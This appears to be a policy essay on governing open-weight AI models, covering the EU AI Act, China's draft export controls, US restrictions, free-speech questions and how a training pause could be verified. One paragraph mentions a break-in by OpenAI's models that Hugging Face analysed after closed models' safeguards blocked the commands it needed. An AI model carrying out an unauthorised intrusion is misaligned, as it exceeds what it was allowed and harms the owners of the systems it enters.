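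The EU's AI Act already exempts developers that publish weights under a free licence from some of the paperwork that closed developers must give regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, as a closed developer would.

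Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but for open weights a recall could remove only the official copy.

People who alter a model mostly fall outside the Act's duties for developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as the developer of the altered model only if they used more than about a third of the original training compute. One gaming card would need about 770 years to do that much computing for Kimi K2.5. This threshold exempts hobbyists and researchers from rules meant for large companies, but it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals with little compute.

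A developer can avoid national testing rules by publishing from another country. Özcan and colleagues found that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly, and that safety practices differ greatly between countries. Amodei concludes that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

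### China's draft export controls

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could do more than any other government to stop their release. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers that day, while a public consultation ran until 15 November.

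The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and of large models trained on what China classes as "core data". It would restrict exports of AI tools that search for software flaws. But *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports that open-source releases of restricted technology would get almost automatic licences. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, online access to a restricted model, or light versions that run on a user's own device. The exemptions therefore cover much of what a home user would want.

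DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration within a week, according to an account linked to Chinese state television. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the draft appeared. That model is Kimi K3 with further training, so it should exceed the limit of two trillion weights, which has evidently not stopped large releases so far. Officials will find it harder to decide how to classify a general model that can also write cyberattacks, since a ban on malicious-code technology could cover it and a near-automatic licence could permit it.

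Webster doesn't think Beijing has decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. According to the Atlantic Council, Xi also presented China as a provider of public goods in AI, so a sudden end to open releases would hurt China diplomatically. Webster infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state watches domestic networks closely and the best models need expensive hardware.

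### What came of the American debate

The United States has wavered on restricting Chinese developers and has not banned their models. An official panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but by June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods to a firm on that list. Listing a developer could cut off its chip supply, but it wouldn't by itself stop Americans from downloading its weights.

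After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly list some Chinese companies, and suspected that the golden age of open releases was ending. By mid-October, the administration had not listed the open-model developers over distillation, and Chinese companies were still publishing strong models.

In mid-October, Congress was considering two proposals for narrower limits on government use. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The ban would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by retraining,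 compressing, merging or distilling the originals.

The rule on derivatives would be hard to enforce. An inspector with both sets of weights could often recognise a retrained copy. But a distilled model is trained on another model's answers and contains no copied weights, so an inspector would need the developer's training records. CTB with Zhou Zhou expect the proposals to affect private companies anyway, because a supplier that wants government contracts may avoid Chinese models altogether.

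A wider ban on business use would mainly affect people who obey the law, as Amodei argued in July. It would also have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 that month to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious commands it had to send. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Brookings adds that bans weaken American companies' incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

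Governments could instead give businesses an alternative to Chinese models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls for the US government to make safer American open models a national priority. The startup Reflection AI released one in October called Beam, which has 501 billion weights. Good American models could draw law-abiding users away from Chinese ones, though attackers would still choose whichever model served them best.

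### Hosting companies and home computers

Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government could start by regulating the sites that distribute weights and the companies that rent out servers to run them. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gives weights away to sell the technology around them. If so, rules on hosting could also affect the business behind some open releases. Just Security warns that requiring identity checks before every download would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

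These rules would work best on the largest models. Most people can't run Kimi K3 without a host, and its compressed weights take 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. A 20-gigabyte model that fits on a gaming card takes 27 minutes. If the main sites removed it, people could pass it on through foreign sites, file-sharing networks or a memory stick.

A home computer is also hard for a government to detect. The 40,000 gaming cards needed for a 10²⁶-operation run would draw about 23 megawatts, so their owner would need a large grid connection and a building full of cooling equipment. A single card draws less power than a kettle. A government can inspect a few hundred large data centres, but it would have to monitor millions of private computers to know what people run at home.

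A government could ask chipmakers to build limits on AI training into graphics cards. Nvidia built a similar limit into some gaming cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining, but within about a year miners had software that removed it. A limit on AI training would be harder to design, because running a model uses much the same arithmetic as training one.

The American proposals described here don't forbid individuals from running a model, and the EU AI Act exempts purely personal use from the duties it places on users. Governments can still prosecute people for what they do with a model and control other things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. These measures do little about an accident with a self-improvement loop, which might need nothing beyond the computer it runs on.

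### Are weights speech?

An American law against publishing weights would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and refused one to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to share an encryption program and a paper about it. He sued, and a federal appeals court held that source code was protected speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

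*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains why the case decided less than many programmers believe. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then settled, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts adopted its reasoning but didn't always block restrictions on code. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that code for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

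Rozenshtein thinks weights have a much weaker claim to free speech protection than source code. People write and read source code, but not even an expert can read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something. He doesn't think they qualify just because people can learn about a model by studying them, since people can also learn about padlocks by studying a padlock. He allows exceptions for someone who publishes weights as a protest and for a ban that stops people from using a model at all. In 2024 he thought most users didn't need the weights because they used hosted services. That argument is less convincing now that many more people and companies run open models themselves.

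Other lawyers disagree. One Lawfare article argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which courts protect most strictly. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that weights may have some constitutional protection, but that this doesn't make every safety law invalid.

The way a law restricts open release could matter as much as whether model weights count as protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but it classes limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts are especially wary of such requirements. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are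 speech, and advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In a 1965 film licensing case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt review by a judge.

Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model. If so, the government could more easily stop a company from publishing a dangerous model than stop a researcher from publishing a method that made such models cheap to train. The method could matter more than the model for self-improvement on home computers.

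### What verifying a pause would take

Governments could also ask developers to stop or slow down for a while. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Each would also need proof that the others had stopped, because a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

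Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. A silo is a fixed structure with one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it. A data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. The chips and electricity are ordinary commercial goods, and a developer can split a run between several sites.

Inspectors would have to know where the large stocks of chips are and what they are being used for. Chipmakers' sales records would help locate the chips, though they would omit smuggled ones. To learn how the chips are being used, inspectors would need access to the data centres or trustworthy records of the work. Even then, reinforcement learning could be hard to distinguish from normal service, because much of it consists of a model attempting problems, as it does for users. Anthropic cites the treaty that eliminated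 American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as evidence that verification can work, but says such systems took decades to build.

A pause on large training runs would also let research on methods continue. If methods improved sixfold during a one-year pause, the first run afterwards would achieve as much as the run it replaced would have with six times the computing power. Developers could avoid that jump only by limiting smaller experiments too, but these are much harder to detect, and inspectors would not see self-improvement loops running on home computers.

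### If the leaders slow down and open developers don't

A company can pause on its own without verification. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic had written in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which laboratory was ahead.

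Suppose instead that all the leading closed developers stopped completely while open developers carried on. If *d* is the share of the open developers' progress that depends on the leaders, for instance through distillation, then

lag after the pause = lag before − (1 − *d*) × length of the pause

With a lag of four months, the results are as follows.

| Length of pause | Open developers independent (*d* = 0) | Half their progress depends on the leaders (*d* = 0.5) |
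|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2.6 months behind | 3.3 months behind |
| 4 months | Level | 2 months behind |
| 8 months | 4 months ahead | Level |

The leading developers could pause for six weeks without losing their lead, whether or not developers who publish their weights depend heavily on them. An eight-month pause would give those developers the lead unless they did depend heavily on the leaders. A longer pause would be possible if open models are eight to ten months behind, as private tests suggest, but relying on the highest estimate would be risky.

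A pause would also shorten the head start that defenders get from each new closed model. If the leaders stopped for six weeks and independent followers didn't, hospitals and software companies would have 2.6 months instead of four to prepare for the next dangerous ability, because closed models would show it later while open models would gain it at the same time as before. The leaders could make up for this by giving defenders their existing models and using the pause to help with repairs.

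A longer slowdown would require open developers to slow down too. Limits on chips and distillation might slow them without their consent, though Chinese companies have kept finding ways around both. An agreement would have to include the Chinese government, which can stop a release before it happens. In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, having already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. None of these measures limits training or the release of weights.
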